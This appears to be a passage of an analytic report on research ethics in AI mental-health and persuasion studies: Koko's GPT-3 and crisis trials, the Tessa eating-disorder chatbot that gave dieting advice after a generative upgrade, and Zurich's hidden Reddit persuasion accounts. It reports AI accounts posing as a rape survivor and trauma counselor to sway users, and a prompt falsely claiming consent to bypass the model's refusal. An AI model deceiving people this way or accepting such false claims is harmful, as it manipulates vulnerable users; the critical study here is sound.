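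A person stood between GPT-3 and the recipient, and there was a label, so the worst version of the story, in which unsuspecting people confided in a hidden chatbot, is wrong. But recipients could not tell how much of a message a person had written, and the helpers didn't know which program they were using. Morris's defense was that users knew about the feature. He did not claim that Koko had told them it was running a test, what the test was for or what could go wrong. Informed consent requires all of that.

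### Morris's case for an exemption

Morris said that Koko did not need informed consent. He gave several reasons to Vice and Business Insider:

- everyone who uses the service has to give consent when they join;
- the test added no risk and involved no deception;
- Koko collects no names, email addresses or other identifying details;
- this was a product feature and not a university study, and he had no plans to publish it;
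- a university would have classed it as "exempt", as had happened with more complex research by Koko.

He was probably right that the law did not require consent. Koko had no federal funding, he told NBC, so the Common Rule did not apply. His claim that the test would have been exempt even under the Common Rule is much weaker. The exemption for harmless behavioral studies covers only adults who have agreed beforehand to take part, and most of Koko's users were adolescents. The exemption for research on existing records would not cover Koko's changes to new messages. Changing people's messages to study the effect is an intervention under the rule, even if the people are anonymous.

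Morris's point about not publishing is stronger, because a trial meant only to decide whether to keep a feature may not count as research. But he then publicly presented the results as a lesson about machines and empathy, and told Vice that he wanted to curb enthusiasm for replacing therapists with GPT-3.

A review board might have waived consent if it had judged the risk minimal, but Koko did not consult one. Alex John London, who directs an ethics center at Carnegie Mellon University, said organizations should seek review even when they are not required to. He asked how Koko had made sure that the people in the test "were not the most vulnerable users in acute psychological crisis."

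Morris answered that Koko "always" directs users at higher risk to crisis lines and that it had monitored the replies closely. "Always" is too strong, because Koko's crisis-detection software caught only 64% of the crisis posts in a sample of more than 10,000 (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*). Human moderators checked the posts the software was unsure about, and the software may have improved by 2022, but some people in crisis will have stayed in the ordinary queue.

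John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose" what they are doing. He said Koko's helpers had no proper training, and in his view AI made that problem worse. An untrained helper may not notice when a fluent AI-written draft gives bad advice.

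Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called using such technology without telling users "grossly unethical". He was more careful in *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, where he found it "somewhat murky" whether users had known and consented, and condemned the test only if they had not. He wanted clear consent, review by an independent committee, privacy protection and a notice that the technology was experimental. Koko had obtained no independent review, even by the account most favorable to it, and its label did not mention an experiment.

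Koko responded that its clinical advisory board would discuss IRB approval for future work, and Morris told NBC he was looking into having an outside board review product changes.

### Two trials on people in crisis

Koko had been randomizing people in crisis for years before this. In August and September 2017, it randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups as they signed up, using the same tool it normally used to test things like the app's color palette. Later, 1,580 of them wrote posts that Koko classified as a crisis, and all 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. Koko asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use one. Those who were reluctant could then read short answers to common worries, such as the fear that calling a hotline will bring the police, which happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

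Several hours later, Koko asked users whether they had used any of the services. Only 41% replied, and people at high risk were slightly less likely to do so. Jaroszewski and colleagues reported that 48.9% of respondents in the treatment group and 39.8% in the control group said yes. The researchers ended by asking to what extent users should know that an app may be manipulating their experience to test something, but they did not answer the question.

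Five years later Koko ran another trial, and this time Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University in New York, and her lab analyzed the data. The participants were 18 to 25 years old and used Discord, Facebook Messenger, Telegram or Tumblr. Koko identified them using a list of more than a thousand keywords. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, another study by Koko and Stony Brook, describes a similar list of over 1,300 terms, including slang and deliberate misspellings. People who searched Tumblr for these terms received a direct message in which Kokobot introduced itself and asked them to type "hi".

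In the 2022 crisis trial, each person went through the following steps:

1. The person arrived on Koko's platform and saw a privacy policy and terms of service, according to which Koko could use their data for research.
2. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with.
3. If the answer suggested that they were at risk, the chatbot asked whether the problem was suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an eating disorder, abuse or something else.
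4. Software randomly assigned them either to a control group, which got the number of a crisis hotline, or to a group that got a "single-session intervention" lasting about a minute.

The intervention was an online questionnaire. It first asked people to promise to check their notifications the next day, and showed them a picture of a cat whichever way they answered. It then asked about the cause of their distress, their ways of coping and the people they might turn to. At the end it put together a safety plan for them to save as a screenshot, along with contact details for a hotline.

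The trial had 374 participants. The researchers' preprint (a paper posted before journal publication) reports that ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen more in the intervention group than in the control group, and that people in the intervention group were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources Koko gave them.

These results are encouraging for something so short and cheap, but the follow-up came after only ten minutes and the outcomes were self-reported. People who have just spent a minute on a friendly questionnaire may also be inclined to answer favorably. Research on a similar tool was less encouraging. In the follow-up survey of *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, no participant reported using a crisis service, and only three reported it in separate daily surveys.

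### What the press got wrong

Some reports of the trial were inaccurate. In the blog post *'Horribly Unethical'*, Downes repeats a news headline that a startup had experimented on "suicidal teens". The participants were 18 to 25, so a few may have been teenagers, but none were minors if they gave their true ages. Not all were suicidal, since the trial also took people who reported an eating disorder or abuse.

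The intervention was a fixed questionnaire whose text people had written in advance, though Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) described it as "powered by AI". Koko used software to find the participants and guide them through the steps, but no chatbot composed advice for people in crisis. The article also wrongly called Morris a professor at Stony Brook, apparently confusing him with Schleider.

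The fixed text also matters ethically because a review board could have read every word of it before anyone in crisis saw it, which would have been impossible with GPT-3's replies.

### What the university's board decided

Although the trial involved 374 people, the preprint describes it as "nonhuman subjects research", a judgment reached "in consultation with" Stony Brook's IRB. The phrase means that, in the board's view, the university's own part in the work did not involve human subjects as the regulation defines them. Schleider explained that Koko's staff had designed the study, recruited the participants and collected the data. Her lab only analyzed records from which Koko had removed identifying details, and the board had ruled only on that analysis.

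Cornell had used almost the same reasoning for Facebook's experiment, and Harvard's board had taken a similar approach to the 2017 trial when it approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data". In each case a company ran the intervention, and a university board considered only how the data was used afterwards. Grimmelmann's complaint about "IRB laundering" is stronger here than it was against Facebook, because software had selected these people because they showed signs of crisis.

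Koko and its academic partners were also not fully separate. Schleider co-wrote the preprint, and Grohol lists her as a member of Koko's advisory board in January 2023, along with Matthew Nock, the Harvard psychologist who worked on the 2017 trial. This doesn't show that either of them designed a trial or misled a review board. But a company's advisers have some opportunity to influence what it tests, and a review board that looks only at the data analysis has no reason to ask about that influence.

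The GPT-3 test had no outside review. In the crisis trial, a board reviewed the university's part, but there is no sign that anyone independent weighed the risks to participants. Koko did not get informed consent for either test. Both times it relied on people's acceptance of its general terms, which explained what it might do with their data but did not describe the test.

The crisis trial put people at greater risk than the GPT-3 test did, but it is better documented because the researchers wrote a paper about it. Outsiders know about the GPT-3 test mainly because Morris tweeted about it. Grohol doubts it would have come out otherwise, and some people worry that the reaction to his tweets taught other companies to keep quiet.

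### Does asking for consent keep people from help?

Morris defended the crisis trial by arguing that a further consent request would have done harm. He said that if Koko had stopped people at that moment to ask for consent, a great many would have left and lost access to the help. He added that review boards sometimes waive the consent requirement for good reasons, especially in internet research.

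He has a point about how easily people give up. In the 2017 trial, only 21.8% of the people Koko asked said they were very likely to use the crisis services on their screen. A page of legal text would presumably put off some of the others, and the people in the worst state might be the first to leave. Trials like this one are also needed because social media companies routinely show distressed users a hotline number without much evidence about what happens next. A 2026 review of easily accessible suicide prevention, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found 24 studies, only three of which dealt with messages sent to people who had seemed at risk online.

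But this is an argument against asking for consent before giving help, and Koko could have asked afterwards. Everyone in the trial was supposed to get a hotline number, and Koko could have shown it to everyone straight away, as it did in 2017. It could then have explained in a sentence or two that it was testing a one-minute exercise, that only some people would get it, and that anyone could say no. People who refused or closed the window would still have had what the control group got.

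Koko's process already included several questions, so it could plausibly have included one about consent. Koko asked people about their problem and collected their age, gender identity and sexual identity. People in the intervention group also had to answer a question about notifications before they got to their safety plan. Koko could have measured how many people would leave at a short consent question, but Morris gave no figure.

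If Koko had asked people for consent first, fewer would have taken part. Those who stayed might have been calmer or more trusting than those who left, so the results would have been a poorer guide to how the exercise works for everyone. That is a serious problem for a study of 374 people, but it is different from blocking access to help, and a review board would want to know which of the two it was being asked to prevent. Even if the board accepted that asking first would ruin the study, Koko could still have explained the trial in its follow-up message and offered to delete people's answers.

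Someone who is thinking about suicide may tap "I agree" without understanding what they are agreeing to, so whoever designs the trial has to provide most of the protection. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the study did nothing to protect people who felt worse because of the intervention. John Draper, a former director of the national suicide hotline, found the results on hopelessness reassuring, but thought that people who agree to further contact should get as much of it as possible. Morris said that Koko had looked at longer-term effects, but did not say what it had found. An independent board could have asked for those results, and for a plan to help anyone who got worse, before the trial began.

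## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot changed after it was tested

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, began with much of what Koko's tests lacked. Experts wrote its replies in advance, an IRB approved the procedures they used to develop it, and a randomized trial suggested that it helped. The company that ran the software then added a feature that could write new replies. In May 2023, Tessa gave dieting advice to users of the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that was then closing its human helpline.

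### The version that researchers tested

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change harmful thoughts and habits. The course worked better with human moderators, but they spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made it too expensive to offer widely, according to The Hospitalist (2022). In 2018 NEDA funded a team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and the psychiatrist C. Barr Taylor to find a cheaper way to offer it. The team turned the course into a rule-based chatbot, which can send only replies written in advance. It ran on a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

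The program had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as critical comments, exercise and bingeing. The introduction warned users that nobody was moderating in real time and that some replies might seem off.

The team published its trial as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). The 700 participants were women at high risk of an eating disorder, with an average age of 21. The researchers randomly assigned 352 to receive access to Tessa and the other 348 to a waitlist.

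| Chatbot group compared with waitlist | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | fell more (d = 0.20, p = .03) | fell more (d = 0.19, p = .04) |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | fell more (d = 0.29, p = .003) | no significant difference |
| Odds of still having no clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (1.26 to 3.59) |

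Tessa made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. The other effects on symptoms were small. An effect of d = 0.20 means that a randomly chosen woman from the chatbot group would have improved more than a randomly chosen woman from the waitlist about 56% of the time. The odds ratios are more impressive. If 80% of the waitlist group had stayed free of a disorder for six months, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean just under 90% of the chatbot group had. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, called the design "very preliminary", because comparing Tessa with a waitlist shows only whether it is better than nothing.

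The program was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk but not yet ill. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe its development in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. They excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder, even a subclinical one, and told them how to find treatment and reach NEDA's helpline. Their screening questionnaire detects about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, so some people who were already ill could still get in.

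Even before the software changed, NEDA planned to offer Tessa to people whom its developers had excluded from their study. In early 2022 Fitzsimmons-Craft said that the charity would offer the chatbot on its website both to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder. She called this the fastest move from research to practice she had ever seen.

### What the researchers found in the transcripts

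Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages. Of these, 210 had completed a screening survey that asked for their informed consent. The other 2,199 were recruited through social media and reached the chatbot by text or Facebook Messenger. Seven members of the team read the transcripts, looking for bad replies.

Experts had written Tessa's script, but the chatbot still praised some unhealthy answers. When it asked users to name a small goal for healthy eating, one answered, "Don't eat." Tessa told this person to "pat yourself on the back". Another user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognize such a moment. The writers had assumed that people would give healthy answers, and the program praised whatever they wrote.

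Chan and colleagues replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. If a user wrote "Don't eat", Tessa would now thank them for thinking about the question. This reply no longer praised the user for planning to starve, but the researchers acknowledged that it didn't address the plan either.

Some repairs caused new faults. In January 2020 the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number. This minor change broke the opt-out function, leaving users without a way to withdraw. One user typed "STOP" and "GO AWAY" but kept receiving messages.

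The review took at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. The team checked 26,305 lines of user comments after March 10, 2020, and found only a few minor errors. The researchers still recommended regularly reviewing the transcripts after a program is finished, because any later change might introduce new problems.

### From the upgrade to the withdrawal

In 2022 Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Michiel Rauws, the company's founder and chief executive, called it an "enhanced question and answer feature" that was part of a general systems upgrade. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose answers that nobody had written or checked.

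The first known complaint came that October. Tessa had advised Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. She thought this encouraged a dieting mentality. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts that NEDA passed on her screenshots and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says there was another incident in early 2023, this time involving the generative feature.

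In a call on March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that it would lay them off and wind down the service. Wells (2023), in *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders*, broadcast a recording of the call, in which the charity's board chair announced "a transition to Tessa" planned for around June 1. The decision became national news on May 24. A NEDA spokesperson assured a reporter that Tessa "can't go off script", according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*.

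Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot a few days later. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its list of ideas included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating fewer calories than she burned. It also recommended that she count calories and weigh herself. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that, by Maxwell's account, it also suggested buying calipers to measure her body fat.

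Maxwell posted about the conversation on Instagram. She told Chris Morris that NEDA officials first called her claims a lie, then deleted that comment after she sent them screenshots (*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, 2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and got similar advice. NEDA took the chatbot offline on May 30, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

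### Who knew about the change

NEDA, Cass and Fitzsimmons-Craft gave different accounts to Michigan Public:

| | NEDA (Liz Thompson, chief executive) | Cass (Michiel Rauws) | Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative feature | Cass never told NEDA, which would not have approved it | NEDA's contract covered it | Her team tested only pre-written replies, because AI "isn't ready for this population" |
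| Snack advice, October 2022 | NEDA forwarded the complaint | The reply was pre-written and did not come from generative AI | Her team did not write it, and it was not in the original program |
| Incident in early 2023 | Thompson does not know what Rauws means | The generative feature produced the answer, NEDA reported it, and Cass dealt with it at once | No comment reported |

Rauws and Thompson could both be right about the contract, since an agreement may let a company upgrade its software without requiring it to explain what the upgrade does. But such a clause would settle only the dispute between Cass and NEDA. Tessa's users were not party to the contract, and the researchers' evidence did not cover the new feature, whether or not NEDA had agreed to it.

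The snack advice is harder to explain. Tessa used some of X2AI's general-purpose modules as well as the eating-disorder script, so Cass's system may have contained pre-written text that Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had never seen. That would fit both accounts, though neither side has offered this explanation. If it is right, a chatbot like Tessa can't be called safe just because it is rule-based; an expert in eating disorders also has to have read all the rules.

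The early 2023 incident matters most for judging NEDA. If Rauws's account is accurate, someone at the charity had seen a generated answer break its guidelines months before its spokesperson promised that Tessa could not go off script. Rauws said privacy rules kept him from giving details, so outsiders can't check his account. Fitzsimmons-Craft also seems to have been unaware of the upgrade. In May 2023 she was still telling WHYY, in *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, that Tessa couldn't "go off the rails". After the failure, Thompson said NEDA was waiting to hear how the diet advice had got into "a closed program", according to Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its 'harmful' on weight loss*, but the program had stopped being closed months earlier.

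### Approval for one version, release of another

An ethics board approves a specific plan, and a trial measures how a specific product affects the group it was tested on. By 2023 Tessa still had the same name, charity and published trial, but users could receive answers from a generative feature that had not been part of that trial. No trial had tested the feature on people with eating disorders or at risk of them.

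Ethics review could not catch this because the research had ended. The original trial fell under the Common Rule because US federal agencies had helped fund it. But offering the finished chatbot on a website was a service, and upgrading it was ordinary product development, which no ethics board had to review. Some proposed oversight standards would require new approval when a model changes, but no such requirement applied to Tessa.

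The upgrade also made the developers' method of checking much less useful. When a pre-written reply turns out to be harmful, as some of Tessa's early ones did, rewriting it fixes the problem for every later user. A generative chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so blocking one bad answer does little to prevent the next. Rauws said that Cass had dealt with the early 2023 answer right away, but Tessa still recommended a diet to Maxwell in May.

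Pre-written replies often fail to fit what the user has said, as "Don't eat" showed, and in 2022 Chan and colleagues hoped to eventually use the transcripts to train an AI-driven version. Adding generative AI was therefore not a strange idea. Researchers have since tested a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, in a trial with consent. Cass's mistake was to give NEDA's users a generative feature without a study of that kind.

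### Why ordinary diet advice can harm these users

Losing one to two pounds a week is standard advice that doctors consider generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. The advice is not appropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia, according to the Wall Street Journal text in the AI Incident Database. Maxwell said the advice might sound benign to most people, but that a focus on losing weight "really fuels the eating disorder".

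A standard questionnaire that clinicians use to measure the severity of an eating disorder helps to explain this. It includes the question "Have you tried to limit the amount of food you eat?", and each day of trying raises the score. Someone who followed Tessa's advice would therefore have scored as more ill. Treatment, by contrast, teaches people to eat regularly and to recognize how dieting keeps the disorder going. Counting calories and weighing themselves every day can also become compulsive for these patients, though not for most dieters.

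A general-purpose chatbot often can't tell that the person asking about calories is ill. *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reports that answers from such chatbots could be making people's eating disorders worse. Tessa's operators knew its users were likely to be vulnerable, because NEDA offered it specifically to people with eating disorders or at risk of them. According to The Daily Beast, some users said they had told Tessa about their disorder before it advised them to diet. An eating-disorder charity's name on the page probably also made the advice more persuasive.

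How much harm Tessa did is unclear. Maxwell and Conason both work in the field and were trying the chatbot out, so they recognized the advice as bad. A patient who had just taken the charity's screening test might not have recognized this or complained.

### What closing the helpline took away

NEDA's helpline received 69,718 requests for help in 2022. About six paid staff ran it with up to 200 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. One volunteer described a suicidal 11-year-old whose parents did not believe in eating disorders, and said that some people came back repeatedly because the chat line was all they had.

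According to WHYY, the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and took 6 to 11 days to reply to messages. NEDA's managers said volunteers without crisis training were hearing from more and more people in danger, which raised the charity's legal liability. Staff also felt overwhelmed and had formed a union to ask for more support. They learned of the closure four days after notifying NEDA that the union vote had been certified, and accused the charity of retaliation. NEDA denied any connection.

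NEDA later said that ending the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions that people had confused, but its own announcements had made them easy to confuse. Besides the board chair's remarks to staff, there was an email in which the charity told volunteers that it would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, and named Tessa.

After NEDA's helpline closed, people who did not want to use Tessa could still text Crisis Text Line, a separate service staffed by volunteers, or call the national crisis line, but neither specializes in eating disorders. Chan and colleagues had sent people who were too ill for their study to NEDA's helpline, so its closure also removed part of the original safety plan. After NEDA withdrew Tessa too, it directed people to a screening tool and a map of treatment providers. In October 2026, its website's "Get Help" menu listed a screening tool, a treatment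 finder and advice on helping someone else.

### Later trials with scripted chatbots

Eating-disorder researchers have mostly kept to pre-written chatbot replies since then. The most informative trial enrolled people whom Tessa's developers had excluded. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) recruited patients aged 16 and over who were waiting for treatment at Australian psychology clinics. Their chatbot, ED ESSI, gave each patient a single 30-minute session on the effects of starvation, the cycle that keeps a disorder going, and regular eating. Former patients and health professionals helped design it and chose pre-written replies as the safest option.

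Monash University's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers registered it in advance. Patients received the study information from clinics when they joined the waitlist, and consented in writing through an online form. A doctor had already assessed each patient as part of the referral, which let the researchers exclude anyone at high medical or psychiatric risk. The researchers also built in an alert for signs of danger, which one participant set off by accident, and the team followed up.

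Even this consent process could confuse people. Clinics sent the study link in the same email as their own registration link. The researchers think some patients opened the study link by mistake and stopped before joining, when they realized it was for research.

Sixty people completed the trial, 30 with the chatbot and 30 with online information sheets on the same topics. On a scale from 0 to 6, average eating-disorder severity in the chatbot group fell from 4.0 to 3.5 after one month (d = 0.40) and to 3.1 after three months (a further d = 0.29). In the control group it fell from 4.0 to 3.9 and then 3.7. The difference between the groups' progress was statistically significant (p = .003), as it was for anxiety and for how much the disorder disrupted people's lives. Depression fell significantly within the chatbot group, but the change did not differ significantly from the control group's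 (p = .25), a weaker result than the paper's abstract suggests.

By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 controls. The difference is encouraging, but all 11 people who had not started cited cost as a reason, which a chatbot can do little about. The extra treatment may also explain some of the chatbot group's improvement by then. Patients knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and Gemma Sharp, who led the study, owns the chatbot. The trial is good evidence that ED ESSI deserves a larger test, preferably against another chatbot.

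Sharp has also studied a scripted chatbot after its public release, the stage at which Tessa went wrong. Sharp and Hu (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, surveyed 230 users aged 13 to 64 over six months. Average satisfaction was 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada. Users who answered questions before and after a short exercise tended to report better mood and body image afterwards. But people chose whether to respond, and the study had no control group. Anyone who left because JEM had upset them would probably be missing from these figures.

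Fitzsimmons-Craft's team has also continued to work on scripted chatbots, now on the platform of another company, Wysa. A $3.7 million federal grant funds a study of about 800 adults with eating disorders who are not in treatment. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* describes the chatbot as a closed system in which experts wrote the conversations. The study excludes people with anorexia or a high risk of suicide, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*.

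The team is also adapting its prevention program for teenagers in a trial registered as NCT07094503. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)* describes plans to randomize 400 young people in the United States to either five chatbot modules over three months or a six-month wait. Participants must be at risk of an eating disorder but not already have one, even at a subclinical level. The main outcome is concern about weight after six months. Because the control group is again a waitlist, the trial will not resolve Attia's objection.

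The trial began in June 2024, and the researchers had planned to finish by May 30, 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Adolescent Chatbot*. They have since raised the upper age limit from 17 to 19, which outsiders can see because the trial is publicly registered. They were still recruiting when DecenTrialz's *Testing a Digital Chatbot Program to Prevent Eating Disorders* was last updated, on July 15, 2026.

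## The University of Zurich's hidden AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on Reddit to test how well a language model can change people's minds. They used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. An ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand, which did not happen with Facebook's mood experiment or Koko's test of GPT-3. But the committee could only give advice, and the researchers did not follow all of it. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor.

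### How the accounts worked

Reddit is made up of forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing enough to reconsider awards it a "delta". The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion, and described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that they circulated without their names:

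1. A model filtered out new posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023.
2. A program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how easy the post was to read.
3. In the "Personalization" condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
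4. Models wrote 16 possible replies.
5. Another model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

The researchers said that one of them also read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, takes these figures from the researchers' own comments on Reddit. The other 13 accounts made about 10 to 15 posts a day, in a forum that averages 7,000 a day. The study's abstract says users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, and warns that such accounts could "seamlessly blend" into online communities. That is true only of the accounts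 that survived, since Reddit had already hidden most of them, for whatever reason.

### How persuasive the AI was

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | What the model used | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% (12% to 23%) |
| Personalization | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18.0% (13% to 25%) |
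| Community Aligned | The post, after training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% (5% to 14%) |
| Human baseline | – | 2.7% (2% to 3%) |

These rates are three to six times the human rate, but the comparison is imperfect because the human figure includes people who wrote quick comments, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers partly addressed this by ranking the AI against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The personalized replies did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of the "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. They also found that the AI's speed did not explain its lead.

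Deleted posts are a bigger problem because they made up 55% of the sample. If people the AI failed to persuade were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was, unless the human baseline lost posts in the same way. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of only 7.7%. That rate can't be compared directly with the human figure because it covers more comments than the analysis did.

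The AI could also invent a life story to suit its argument, and a person who did the same might also do better than 2.7%. The abstract gives no separate result for comments with invented stories, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from false testimony.

The most intrusive part of the experiment was personalization, for which the researchers profiled people without asking them. The personalized and generic replies differed by only 1.2 points. If each condition had about 160 posts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than three times in four, so the result is no clear evidence that personalization helped.

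### Invented survivors and inferred traits

Psychologists often mislead volunteers about the purpose of a study, but the volunteers know that they are in one. The Reddit users did not, and the AI accounts also posted falsehoods about painful subjects. In February 2025, on a post about sexual violence against men, one account commented as a man who had been the victim of statutory rape at 15. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces the comment, which said that he was "not especially traumatized" and that women generally suffer more. A discussion like this is likely to attract real survivors, who may have compared their own reactions with the invented man's.

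Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum's moderators listed other invented identities, including a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A reader in distress might give a supposed counselor's opinion extra weight, or even ask for help.

The researchers described no screening for vulnerable people. The only filter on posts mentioned in the abstract was for recent events. In the personalized condition, the researchers had a model read 100 of each person's messages, but they used it only to tailor the arguments. They could also have had it look for signs of distress and skip users who showed them. The model's instructions listed age groups starting at 18 to 24, so it had no option for children other than "unknown".

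The same instructions falsely told the model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt, which the researchers had published themselves. The false claim was probably meant to stop the model from refusing to profile real people. If so, the researchers disabled a safeguard by claiming consent they had decided not to seek.

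### Why the ethics advice did not bind

Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on diseases or on the structure and functioning of the human body. It generally does not cover research on persuasion in healthy people, so no law obliged the team to seek ethics review. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) allows project managers to ask a faculty committee for a review, often because a funder or publisher wants one. The policy lists deception and experiments on unaware people among the designs that can harm participants, but does not require review even for those.

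The committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the Reddit study in 2024, along with three others from a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. It considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding".

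r/changemyview bans bots and undisclosed AI content, so the team could not have followed that advice and still run a hidden experiment there. The committee may not have known which forum the team would choose. But the researchers knew the rule by the time they disclosed the study, because they apologized for breaking it and argued that the subject's importance justified it.

The researchers wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study. They also told Reddit users that the committee had agreed that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. These statements are compatible with the university's account. The committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a positive opinion, a negative one, or a positive one with conditions. The university described the three points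 as advice, so the researchers could have a positive opinion and still ignore the advice. Had the study been run at a US university with a federal grant, it could not have started without a board's approval.

The plan also changed after the review. The moderators wrote in *META*, their announcement to users (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which cover several studies before all the details are settled. Under the rules of procedure, researchers "should" apply again if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the faculty's ethics checklist.

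That test could easily miss this change. The Philosophische Fakultät Ethikkommission's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022) appears to be Zurich's, although the copy does not name the university. Its questions include whether people will take part unknowingly, whether researchers will mislead them, and whether they will have to reveal sensitive information. For a hidden study, the answers to the first two questions are already "yes". The third covers only what people are asked to disclose, so it does not cover a model guessing someone's politics from old posts.

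The researchers had preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to hide unwelcome results, but it does not include an ethical review. It also let outsiders check the researchers' later statements. The researchers said they had used only broad personal traits and had protected privacy with a two-step process. The Decoder found that this did not fully match the preregistration, which included instructions to use personal information to make the arguments more persuasive.

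### From disclosure to new rules

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologize, review its oversight and advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the committee could not prevent publication. The university also wrote that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. That assessment of the risks is hard to reconcile with the committee's earlier finding that the study was exceptionally challenging, and with the comments in which the AI posed as survivors.

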